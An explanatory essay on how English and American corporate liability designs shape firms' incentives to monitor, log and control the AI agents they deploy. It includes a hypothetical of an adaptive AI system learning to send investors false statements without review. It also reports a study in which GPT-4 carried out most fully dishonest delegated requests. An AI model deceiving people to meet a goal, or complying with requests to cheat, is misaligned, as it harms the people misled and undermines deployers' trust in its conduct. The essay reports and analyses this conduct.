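# Which corporate liability designs push firms to oversee their AI agents

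## How a company becomes liable for what its agents do

Corporate liability law determines when a company must answer for wrongdoing in its business. A company is a legal person, separate from its owners, directors and staff, and can be sued and prosecuted in its own name. According to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, courts there convicted organisations more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions, though the data are not fully reliable. Many of these cases involve breaches of environmental or trading rules, where the prosecutor need not prove what anyone knew or intended. Convicting a company of fraud is harder because the prosecutor must prove somebody's state of mind.

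Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for their users, such as sending messages or making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. An AI agent can mislead a customer, just as a salesperson can. The rule that makes the company pay for the deception also affects whether overseeing the agent is worth the cost.

### Who is who around an AI agent

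The developer is the company that built the model. The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work in its business, and the user is whoever gives the agent its tasks, often one of the deployer's employees. In practice these roles are not always separate. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) sets out seven steps from collecting training data to monitoring a system in use. A different company may carry out each step, or one company may carry out several.

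Developers can also be liable. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on civil liability for AI. The panel concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* It also thought developers more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But the deployer decides what the agent may do and who checks it, so the deployer's liability matters most for day-to-day oversight.

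In the older legal sense, an agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, such as a sales representative who can sign contracts. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because AI systems have no legal personality.

The Law Commission's 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company uses an advanced AI system to manage all its communications with investors and potential investors. The system adapts as it works, and it learns that it is more likely to win people over if it makes false statements about the company's investment products. It writes and sends the messages without any human input or review, so the company's employees do not know about the false statements. Investors enter into agreements because of those statements.

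### Civil claims, crimes and the mental element

A false statement to an investor can lead to a civil or a criminal case. In a civil case, the investor sues for compensation and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Civil law often makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer did nothing blameworthy, a rule called vicarious liability. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), for example, the House of Lords held the owners of a school boarding house liable for sexual abuse by its warden. Part of the reasoning is that an employer can usually pay and insure, and that it created the risk by putting the employee to work. The Taskforce was similarly firm about software, saying that a business cannot avoid civil responsibility for false information just because a chatbot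 produced it.

Criminal law is more demanding, because most serious offences require the prosecutor to prove a state of mind as well as an act. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, for instance, it is a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly in order to induce someone to enter certain financial agreements. Intent, recklessness and knowledge have settled legal meanings. A person intends a result if they act to bring it about, and a court may also find intent where the result was virtually certain. A person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. Knowledge can include believing something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Some offences have several mental requirements. To prove fraud by false representation, a prosecutor must show that the speaker knew the statement was or might be untrue or misleading, acted dishonestly,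 and meant to make a gain or to cause a loss or the risk of one.

Other offences have no mental element. In *Harrow v Shah*, the High Court convicted the owners of a newsagent's shop of selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16, although an assistant had made the sale while they were out.

### Four ways to attribute a crime to a company

A company has no mind, so for offences with a mental element courts need a rule of attribution, which identifies the people whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Physical acts are rarely difficult to attribute. When an employee drives a dangerous van on the firm's business, the firm is using the van too. Thoughts are harder to attribute. For example, does a company of ten thousand know that a brochure is false if one clerk knows it, or if two employees each know half of the relevant facts? Three of the four designs below answer such questions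 differently, and one avoids them.

Liability through senior managers makes a company guilty only when someone senior enough in it is guilty. Under the older English rule, the identification doctrine, that person must be the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice means the board or someone to whom it has handed full control. The newer senior manager test also covers managers below that level. Parliament introduced it for economic crimes in 2023 and extended it to all offences in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them, as Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. The company is liable if such a person commits an offence within their actual or apparent authority. Good compliance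 work is no defence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*. The identification doctrine still applies alongside the new test, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Under strict vicarious liability, a firm is liable for wrongs that any of its agents commit in their work, whatever their rank and whatever care the firm took. Most American courts apply a criminal version, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), provided the employee meant at least partly to benefit the firm. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, an economic analysis of corporate liability, cite cases that applied it to salesmen, clerical workers and truck drivers, even where the employee broke company policy or disobeyed an express instruction. English criminal law generally limits vicarious liability to offences without a mental element.

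A failure-to-prevent offence works differently, because the company's crime is separate from the employee's. The company is guilty if an associated person, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, commits a listed crime for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. Britain has such offences for bribery (2010), the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) and fraud. The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies only to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. According to the guidance in the Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), prosecutors need not show that any director or senior manager knew of the fraud. They must still prove the underlying fraud to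 the criminal standard, while the company must prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities.

Under mixed liability, the firm always pays a penalty, which starts high but is much lower if the firm monitored its agents, reported what it found and cooperated. American federal judges have used a broadly similar scheme since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines that reduce a firm's penalty if it has carried out certain compliance duties.

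A legal system can apply several of these rules at once. In England, a large company whose sales director defrauds customers may be prosecuted under the senior manager test and for failure to prevent fraud, and the customers may also sue it.

### Working oversight and paper compliance

Arlen and Kraakman divide what a firm can do about misconduct into two groups. Preventive measures, such as financial controls and staff screening, make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without changing the chance that the authorities detect it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance that wrongdoers are sanctioned.

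Arlen and Kraakman had in mind human employees, who may hold back from misconduct if they expect to get caught. Nobody can fine or jail software, so policing an AI agent has to work through the engineers who find and fix its faults and the managers who know their choices are recorded.

For the investor messages, a preventive limit could restrict the agent to quoting returns from an approved database and block any message containing other figures. Paper compliance means policies, training records and sign-offs that look like oversight but do not change what happens. Here it could be a sentence in the company's AI policy that requires accuracy, while the agent's account can still send anything to anyone.

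Tests before release are also preventive. Staff could pose as hesitant investors to check whether the agent exaggerates when accurate answers are not persuading them, and could have authority to delay the launch if it does. But a company can also run a short list of easy questions, file the passing result, and keep relying on it after the agent has changed. If the agent adapts in use, an old test result may be a poor guide to its current behavior.

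A stop control works if a named person can halt all messages at once, including those already queued, and has practised doing so. It exists only on paper if a manual describes it but nobody has tried it, or if using it requires approval from a sales director whose bonus depends on the agent.

Logs are a form of policing. A useful log records every message and the data behind it, is kept where the agent cannot alter it, and is read by someone. Storing logs costs little and proves little by itself, though unread logs can help an investigator later.

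To sample outputs, trained reviewers compare some of the messages with the real terms of the products. This review can exist only on paper even when the company acts in good faith. The Law Commission describes automation complacency, in which people watch a system less actively as it improves because they start to assume it makes no mistakes. A reviewer who approves 300 messages an hour will produce an impressive record of human review but may catch nothing. Sampling is preventive if the reviewer holds messages back until they pass, and policing if the check comes after sending.

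Anyone who finds a false statement has to report it to a person with the power to act, and the company has to tell the regulator and the investors. An incident register is only a formality if it stays empty because the sales team decides what counts as an incident.

Documents are still useful, since reviewers need written standards and courts need records. The test of a measure is whether the outcome would have been any different without it.

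### How the rule changes what a firm spends

A profit-seeking firm will compare the cost of oversight with what it saves. In an invented example, an AI agent causes investors £500,000 of losses a year without oversight. Real monitoring costs £100,000 and cuts the losses to £200,000. A package of policies and training certificates costs £10,000 and does not reduce the losses. Assume that every wrong comes to light, that no senior manager takes part, and that a liable firm pays the amount of the losses. Under mixed liability, it pays double that amount, halved if the court accepts that it monitored and reported.

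| Design | No oversight | Paperwork only | Real monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability through senior managers | £0 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| Strict vicarious liability | £500,000 | £510,000 | £300,000 |
| Failure to prevent | £500,000 | £10,000 if the court accepts it, £510,000 if not | £100,000 |
| Mixed liability | £1,000,000 | £510,000 if the court accepts it, £1,010,000 if not | £300,000 |

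The table gives the firm's total yearly cost, including oversight. Doing nothing is cheapest in the first row, and monitoring is cheapest in the second. In the third, the cheapest choice depends on whether a court can tell paperwork from real oversight. In the fourth, monitoring is cheapest even if the court mistakes paperwork for real oversight, although that mistake cuts the firm's total cost of choosing paperwork by nearly half.

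Real firms have other reasons to watch their agents. Customers leave companies that cheat them, and Arlen and Kraakman accept that for some kinds of wrong the market makes the firm bear the cost without the law. The assumption that every wrong is detected matters more, because many frauds stay hidden and policing measures bring them to light. A firm that reads its logs may have to pay for false statements that would otherwise have cost it nothing.

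## Liability through senior managers

A company that is liable only through its senior managers pays nothing for an AI agent's false statements unless a senior manager takes part in them. In the investor example, this made doing nothing the cheapest choice. English courts still had a serious reason for building much of their law of corporate crime on this design.

### Why fault at the top matters

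A criminal conviction marks the defendant as a wrongdoer, so on this view only wrongdoers should be convicted. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the leading English case, Lord Morris said, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." Suppose a clerk lies to a customer against clear instructions. Convicting the company would brand it as dishonest too, and the fine would fall on shareholders who had never heard of the clerk. McNeill notes in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* that the legal scholar Glanville Williams worried about those shareholders even where the offender was a director.

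A company has no conscience, so the courts had to decide whose fault counts as the company's. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes their answer as a moral argument "by proxy". Directors are moral agents who hold the highest executive authority under the company's constitution and answer to the outside world for what it does. If only their crimes count as the company's, the company is protected against blame without fault, just as its directors are. Ordinary managers differ from directors because someone else inside the company can overrule them.

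The customer can still get compensation from the company under civil law, and the state can prosecute the clerk. In *Tesco*, Lord Diplock accepted that the law may press employers to stop their staff from offending, but saw no justification for punishing an employer who had done everything reasonable to prevent an offence.

The argument seems to fit AI agents well. If a board ordered truthful messages and paid for proper tests, but the agent still made false statements, it is hard to say what the directors did wrong.

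### How the courts drew the line

The identification doctrine began in a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), in which a ship with defective boilers caught fire and its cargo of benzine burned. The managing director, Mr Lennard, knew about the boilers and did nothing (Ma and Ryder 2025, *Progress or stagnation?*). The House of Lords treated his fault as the company's own. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a corporation has neither a mind nor a body, so a court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will".

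Courts began to apply this idea to crimes in 1944, when three companies faced charges over fraud or false documents. In one case, *Moore v Bresler*, a general manager, who was also the company secretary, and a branch sales manager had filed false tax returns. Critics thought the decision reached too far down the hierarchy.

*Tesco v Nattrass* again limited the people whose fault counts as the company's own to those at the top. In September 1969 a Tesco shop was advertising washing powder at a reduced price of two shillings and eleven pence. The reduced packets ran out, and an assistant filled the shelf with packets priced a shilling higher without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. He recorded the special offers as "OK" without checking, and a customer had to pay the higher price. The misleading price was an offence even if nobody intended it, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay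 with "another person" and the company itself had taken reasonable care. The House of Lords held that Clement was another person, because he ran a shop while the people who directed the company were at head office. It also held that Tesco had taken reasonable care by setting up a proper system of supervision.

The judges did not fully agree about who made up that mind. The notes to *The Corporate Agent in Criminal Law* (2020) record that Lord Reid named the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, while Lord Pearson and Lord Diplock also looked to the company's constitutional documents. In *R v Andrews Weatherfoil*, a corruption case from the same period, the Court of Appeal quashed a company's conviction and warned that not every "high executive" could make a company guilty.

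In 2018 this reasoning led the courts to refuse to let a case against Barclays go to trial. During the financial crisis of 2008 the bank had raised £4.4 billion in June and £6.8 billion in November, mostly from Qatari investors, and so avoided a government bailout. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, alleged that Barclays had also paid those investors £42 million and £280 million in hidden commissions, labelled as advisory services. SMB's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”!* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that committees of the board had authority over the deals, so not even the chief executive and the finance director were the bank's directing mind for this purpose.

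No court convicted any executive over the deals, so Barclays is not an example of a proven crime that went unpunished. But the bank would have avoided conviction even if its chief executive had been guilty. An owner who runs a small firm alone is plainly its directing mind, but a large company that makes decisions in committees may not have one that a prosecutor can identify. McNeill is not troubled by this difference because, under the fault principle, it is not unjust for large companies to be harder to convict if their leaders are less often personally involved.

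### The senior manager test

Parliament first worked around the doctrine by creating separate failure-to-prevent offences for bribery and tax evasion. It then changed the rule of attribution itself by introducing the senior manager test in section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now applies that test to every offence.

Under section 250, the prosecutor must prove that a senior manager committed an offence, including any mental element. The manager's role must cover the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The crime must fall within the manager's actual or apparent authority, but nobody needs to have authorised it. In the government's example, a chief financial officer lies about the company's finances, and the company is liable because making statements about its finances is part of the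 job. Conduct that takes place entirely abroad is exempt only if the company would not have been guilty had the conduct been its own.

The test applies to companies of all sizes, and the manager does not have to intend to benefit the firm. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company could be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager diverted the company's own money.

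Without a compliance defence, a company that supervised its managers carefully is as guilty as one that did not. Prosecutors may still decide not to charge it, because their guidance counts a proactive and effective compliance programme as a reason against prosecution, but this reward for oversight is at their discretion. The company may also be unable to settle through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), which suspends a prosecution while the company pays and reforms. Parliament did not extend the list of offences that qualify for a DPA, and most of those on it are economic crimes.

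McNeill thinks the missing defence matters less than it seems, because a company whose senior manager has committed a crime would rarely convince a court that its procedures were good enough. This is probably true of a chief executive, but less obviously true of the kind of manager the new test added, such as a department head who hid a fraud from a vigilant board.

Horder criticised the provision in *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, while it was still a bill. Parliament passed it "completely unchanged", according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so the objections still apply. One objection is that few criteria determine who is a senior manager outside regulated industries such as banking. The term could cover anyone from the head of a multinational to an unpaid spouse who takes the bookings and does the accounts for a family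 business.

Horder also finds the authority condition out of place. Apparent authority comes from the private law of agency, where it protects outsiders who reasonably relied on an agent's power to make a contract. It is unclear why outsiders' beliefs should decide whether a company is guilty of a crime. Under the looser test in the official guidance, the act must be of a type that the manager could do. But that test does not settle whether the company is liable when a manager defies a direct order from the board or abuses a power purely for private gain. In one of Horder's examples, a manager with orders to close a deal by one o'clock breaks the speed limit to get there, and the company apparently becomes guilty of speeding. McNeill doubts that a court would convict the company, since judges have repeatedly held that only a natural person can commit a driving offence.

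The wider test also weakens the moral argument for the design. Senior managers answer to people above them, as other employees do. Horder argues that when a company is guilty because a divisional manager was, the law has in effect made it vicariously liable, which the identification doctrine was meant to avoid. The 2026 Act goes too far if its justification is fault at the very top. If the justification is deterrence, it is odd to stop at senior managers. Horder would prefer a general failure-to-prevent offence with a defence for good procedures.

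It is still unclear how courts will resolve these questions. According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the test by July 2026.

### Why distance from the agent protects the firm

Ma and Ryder, drawing on the Law Commission, suggest that the old doctrine may have discouraged boards from supervising executives directly. A director who looks closely at a deal may learn something that makes the company guilty, and can avoid that risk by leaving the deal to others.

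The same is true of an AI agent. A head of sales might set an agent the goal of raising investment by 20% and look only at the sales figures. If the agent wins investors over with false statements, a prosecutor will struggle to show that this manager knew the statements were or might be untrue. Another head of sales might read a hundred messages a week and find three false ones. If she stops the agent and corrects the messages, neither she nor the company is likely to have committed a crime, but both may have if she lets it run because the quarter is going well.

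The rule therefore punishes a firm for continuing to run an agent after learning that it is dishonest, not for monitoring it. If a firm would always stop a dishonest agent, its only loss from finding out is the cost of monitoring. But a firm that might be tempted to keep the revenue is safer not knowing. Many firms are somewhere in between, because a fault can take weeks to fix and switching the agent off in the meantime is expensive. Their lawyers may prefer that reports about the agent go to junior engineers, whose knowledge does not count as the company's.

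Criminal law limits this tactic, since deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it, and recklessness is enough for some offences. But the prosecutor still has to prove the manager suspected something, and sales figures alone may give no reason for suspicion. The 2026 test helps a little more, since whoever directs an agent is more likely to count as a senior manager if the agent handles a larger part of the business.

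Vague goals may also make people more willing to cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people delegating tasks to machines. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to do it for them.

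| How the participant gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: the participant reported each roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the machine, and their honesty followed the same pattern. The study's explanation is that people who write "report a six every time" have to see themselves as cheats, while people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

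The lowest figure needs some care, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the results held when the analysis used the reported numbers instead of these categories. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents, and nobody faced prosecution. The experiment adds to the legal argument by showing that the instruction that made cheating easiest also revealed least about how the participant expected the machine to cheat. A participant who gave that instruction was in a similar position to a manager who sets a sales target.

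The findings were weaker for instructions in ordinary language, which is how people now usually instruct AI agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. In a later experiment on tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small difference. The vagueness of the goal seems to matter more than the use of AI, though a plain-language instruction such as "get more people to invest" can be as vague as a dial.

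The larger difference was in what the agents did. In the die task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests and human agents carried out 42%, although the humans earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task the figures were 61% and 26%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. If a company replaced its sales staff with such a system, it would therefore lose an informal safeguard against a manager who wants customers misled, because many of the staff would have refused. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Compliance fell most when an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating was added to the end of the user's request. Such a ban costs very little, but liability through senior managers gives a firm hardly any reason to add one.

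Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. They also point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An employer can hint to a salesperson in conversation, but an AI agent's goal is usually in a file. The file helps a prosecutor only if the firm keeps it and the goal in it is revealing.

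### Naming one person for each system

A rule could make one named senior person answer for each agent, so that ignorance would be no excuse. British finance already has a similar rule. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

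Under the regime, each senior manager needs approval from a regulator and has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm must also keep a map of who is responsible for what. In a bank, for instance, the person who holds the chief operations function is responsible for the bank's internal operations and technology. Regulators have published specific expectations for senior managers who oversee algorithmic trading, which is perhaps the closest thing in finance to an AI agent.

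The duty to take reasonable steps is important because it makes ignoring an agent risky for a manager. A regulator can discipline a senior manager in finance for failing to check on the agent, whereas Section 250 requires proof that a manager committed a crime.

The evidence on the regime's effects is mostly favourable but not very strong. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms and senior managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of the senior managers who took part, 94% saw positive changes in behaviour, and around 95% of the firms reported a good effect on individuals. But they were telling their own supervisor about its own rules, and the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms it regulates, as Lindsay Reid pointed out in an article for a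 professional body in finance. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found more caution at the top but less evidence of change further down, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Both surveys collected opinions, which cannot show whether misconduct fell.

Enforcement has been rare. Regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower, but the financial journalist Huw Jones reported after the PRA's evaluation that lawyers were surprised by how few penalties had followed. The small number of cases might mean that managers behave better or that the threat is weak, and there are some signs that it is weak. *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability* (Yonge, Howse and Harding) reports that the government had planned to presume senior managers responsible unless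 they proved otherwise, but dropped the idea before the regime began. The PRA could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts, and found that firms made only limited use of the notices that report misconduct to regulators. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) concludes that the regime was sound in principle but fell short in practice.

Naming a responsible person can also become a formality. Keller and Kokkinis (2022), in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, warn that firms may rely on tick-box measures and mistake compliance with the regime for a good culture. For an AI agent, the test of real oversight would be whether the named person approves its goals, sees samples of its messages and can switch it off. Even a small firm could meet these conditions. But the government is now trying to make the existing regime less burdensome,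 and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) sets out ways to do so while keeping standards high.

Outside finance, no general rule requires a company to name someone responsible for its AI agents. The senior manager test gives it a reason not to, because the named person would probably count as a senior manager and would be more likely to learn about false statements. Even if a company did name someone, it would not be guilty merely because that manager neglected an agent, since neglect is not necessarily fraud. Parliament would have to penalise the neglect itself.

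The company might also choose the person badly. The criminologist John Braithwaite worried about firms that appoint "vice-presidents responsible for going to jail", who take the blame while others keep the power. *The Corporate Agent in Criminal Law* proposes a more radical remedy, treating every officer and employee as the company when they act within their authority. Firms would then gain nothing by keeping reports about an AI agent away from senior managers, since a junior engineer's guilty knowledge would count as much as a director's. A prosecutor would still have to find a person who had that knowledge.

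## Strict liability for everything agents do

Under *respondeat superior*, American federal law already comes close to treating every employee's acts as the company's own. The Supreme Court accepted this form of criminal liability in 1909. Thomas notes in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) that it has shaped federal cases against companies ever since, including those that settle.

### Companies that had told their staff to obey the law

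One well-known example is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. The association asked suppliers to contribute an amount equal to 1% of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that refused. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. The company that appealed, Western International Hotels, had a policy of choosing suppliers on price, quality and service. Managers at its Portland hotel testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. He threatened a supplier anyway, out of anger at the supplier's representative.

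The court held the company liable for the threat. It reasoned that the individuals behind a competition offence are hard to identify in a large, decentralised business, while the company keeps the profits. It also thought staff under pressure to make money were unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law seriously. The court expected liability to stimulate "a maximum effort by owners and managers", and said a company had to enforce its instructions "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". On this reasoning, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had told its AI agent not to mislead investors.

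Twentieth Century Fox had gone beyond issuing instructions and set up a compliance programme. In 1951 the film company had agreed to stop forcing cinemas to take one film in order to get another. In the 1980s a branch manager, Leila Goldstein, told her staff that no town should get *Cocoon* unless it also took *Prizzi's Honor*. The trial judge refused to admit Fox's evidence of its compliance programme, and fined Goldstein $5,000 and the company $500,000. In *United States v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation* (1989), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that a compliance programme, "however extensive", was no defence. It set aside the company's fine, but only because Fox had not had a jury trial.

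The Second Circuit thought that vicarious liability encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes. Business groups later argued to the same court that companies would do less to prevent crime if good policies could not protect them from liability. According to Perkins Coie's *Second Circuit Says No Cutback on Corporate Criminal Liability*, the court avoided the argument and followed the Fox decision. Neither claim is obviously true, and the economic literature supports each under different conditions.

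Thomas agrees with the common complaint that *respondeat superior* is too broad, since it lets courts convict a company whose managers worked hard to stop a rogue employee. He thinks a more serious problem is that it is also too narrow. The prosecutor must find one person who committed every element of the crime, and in a large organisation the elements may be spread among many people. Such a person is harder to find when algorithms make decisions.

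The criminal version of the rule would therefore miss the AI agent that misled investors without any employee knowing. To cover everything agents do, the law would have to make the deployer pay for the agent's act itself, through compensation or a civil penalty. Civil liability would also weaken the objection about blaming the innocent, because the company would be paying a business cost rather than carrying a conviction for dishonesty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes whether the law should impose strict liability on deployers as an open question.

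### Paying for the whole harm

Arlen and Kraakman draw the economic case for strict liability largely from work by Steven Shavell, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Alan Sykes. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will spend money on care for as long as each extra pound prevents more than a pound of harm, so the court does not have to decide how much care is enough. A firm could block messages that contain unapproved figures, have staff check them before they go out, or switch to a different model. It probably knows better than a judge which of these is worth the money, and a judge's standards could be out of date within months. Paperwork reduces the firm's liability only if it reduces the harm.

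Strict liability can also influence choices that courts would find hard to assess. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a bonus for short-run profits, which rewards good salespeople and dishonest ones alike. A court could forbid only the most obvious bad incentives. The goals that firms give their AI agents are hard to assess for the same reason. A court is unlikely to rule that "raise investment by 20%" is an unlawful instruction, but a firm that has to pay for the false statements its agent makes in pursuit of that goal has a reason to choose a different one.

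The firm must also decide how much to use the agent, which economists call its activity level. Suppose an agent earns the firm £1 from each customer conversation and causes £1.20 of harm on average, even after every sensible precaution. If the law requires only reasonable care, the careful firm owes nothing and will use the agent for every customer. Under strict liability, the firm loses 20p on each conversation, so it will use the agent only for work where the agent earns more or does less harm. Shavell made the general point in 1980, and it matters especially for AI agents because they are cheap to copy. A firm has to recruit and train each new salesperson, but it can increase an agent's conversations from a thousand to a million in a few days.

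Polinsky and Shavell would go further and hold a firm strictly liable even for accidents in which the employee was not careless. The employee would pay only for negligence. Under this rule, the deployer of an AI agent would pay even for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented, because that harm is still a cost of using the agent. Sykes proposed a test for which harms to attribute to a business. A business fully causes a harm if closing the business would have reduced the chance of that harm to zero, and partly causes it if closing would only have lowered the chance.

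Companies other than the deployer can also make an agent safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to the whole chain of companies behind an agent, and warns that any company that can reduce the harm but bears none of its cost will invest too little in safety. A deployer might recover part of its losses from the developer under their contract, though a small business may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

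Strict liability could also make firms too cautious. Blycha and colleagues argue that it would impede the use of AI agents unless firms had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Less use is not always bad, because the rule is meant to discourage uses that do more harm than good. But a firm that cannot estimate its liability may also give up worthwhile uses.

The theory assumes that whoever decides on oversight cares about the firm's profits. Arlen and Kraakman accept that this is only partly true of large public companies, and they cite evidence that such companies are more likely to commit crimes when their managers own a smaller share. A head of sales may have collected a bonus and left before the company has to pay for what the agent said. Strict liability gives the company a reason to change how it pays its managers, but it does not penalize them directly.

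### Why a firm may prefer not to know

In the earlier comparison, strict liability made real monitoring the cheapest choice because every wrong was detected. When some wrongs go undetected, the standard answer is to raise the fine to compensate. If *h* is the harm from a wrong and *p* is the chance of detecting it, the fine should be *h/p*. For a wrong that causes £100,000 of harm and has a one in five chance of detection, the fine is £500,000. The firm then pays an average of £100,000 per wrong, equal to the harm.

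The formula stops working when the firm's own oversight changes the chance of detection. Jennifer Arlen described the problem in 1994, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with an example. Without monitoring, five of a firm's agents do something wrong, and each wrong has a one in five chance of detection. If the fine is *F*, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*. With monitoring, only three agents do something wrong, but each wrong has a one in two chance of detection, so the firm expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring.

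Monitoring has prevented two wrongs but made the firm worse off. A higher fine does not help, because the firm pays an average of one and a half fines if it monitors and one if it doesn't, so the increase adds more to its costs when it monitors. In the table below, monitoring costs £150,000 and the other amounts are those used above. The last row, which is not in the original example, shows a preventive measure, such as a filter that blocks false figures, that costs the same as monitoring and prevents the same number of wrongs.

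| The firm's choice | Wrongs | Chance each comes to light | Expected fines | Firm's total cost | Harm plus cost of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 5 | 1 in 5 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 1 in 2 | £750,000 | £900,000 | £450,000 |
| Filter | 3 | 1 in 5 | £300,000 | £450,000 | £450,000 |

Monitoring makes society £50,000 better off but the firm £400,000 worse off. Doubling the fine to £1 million would raise the firm's loss to £650,000. The filter avoids this problem because it prevents wrongs without exposing the ones that remain. This is why Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability works well for preventive measures and badly for policing measures.

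The problem arises even without large fines. If the firm paid only ordinary compensation of £100,000 for each wrong that was discovered, it would expect to pay £100,000 without monitoring and £300,000 with it, including the cost of monitoring.

A firm that finds a false statement also has little reason to tell anyone. If the chance of discovery is one in two, it expects to pay £250,000 by keeping quiet and the full £500,000 by informing the investor and the regulator. It therefore saves money by correcting the agent without disclosing that the agent has already misled investors.

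Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. Recording deters some fraud but also creates evidence of the fraud it doesn't deter. American companies cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination to withhold their records. When the authorities investigated the trading firm Princeton Newport, its trading records led them to a suspect employee, and recordings of its traders' calls were later part of the evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the firm.

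An AI agent's full log can reveal far more than a recorded call. It may contain the goal the firm set, the data the agent looked up and every message it sent to customers. A claimant who obtains the log can find a false statement and perhaps the instruction that led to it. Strict liability therefore gives firms a reason to keep few logs or delete them early.

A firm that records everything may still have trouble convincing its staff that it will use the recordings. Brokers do not know whether anyone will listen to the tapes, and under strict liability they can see that the firm may lose money by listening. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem. With AI agents, the firm has to convince the managers and engineers who set the agents' goals.

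### When monitoring still pays

Monitoring reduces a firm's expected fines if it cuts the number of wrongs by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection. In the example, monitoring raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, a factor of 2.5, so the number of wrongs would have had to fall from five to fewer than two to reduce the firm's expected fines.

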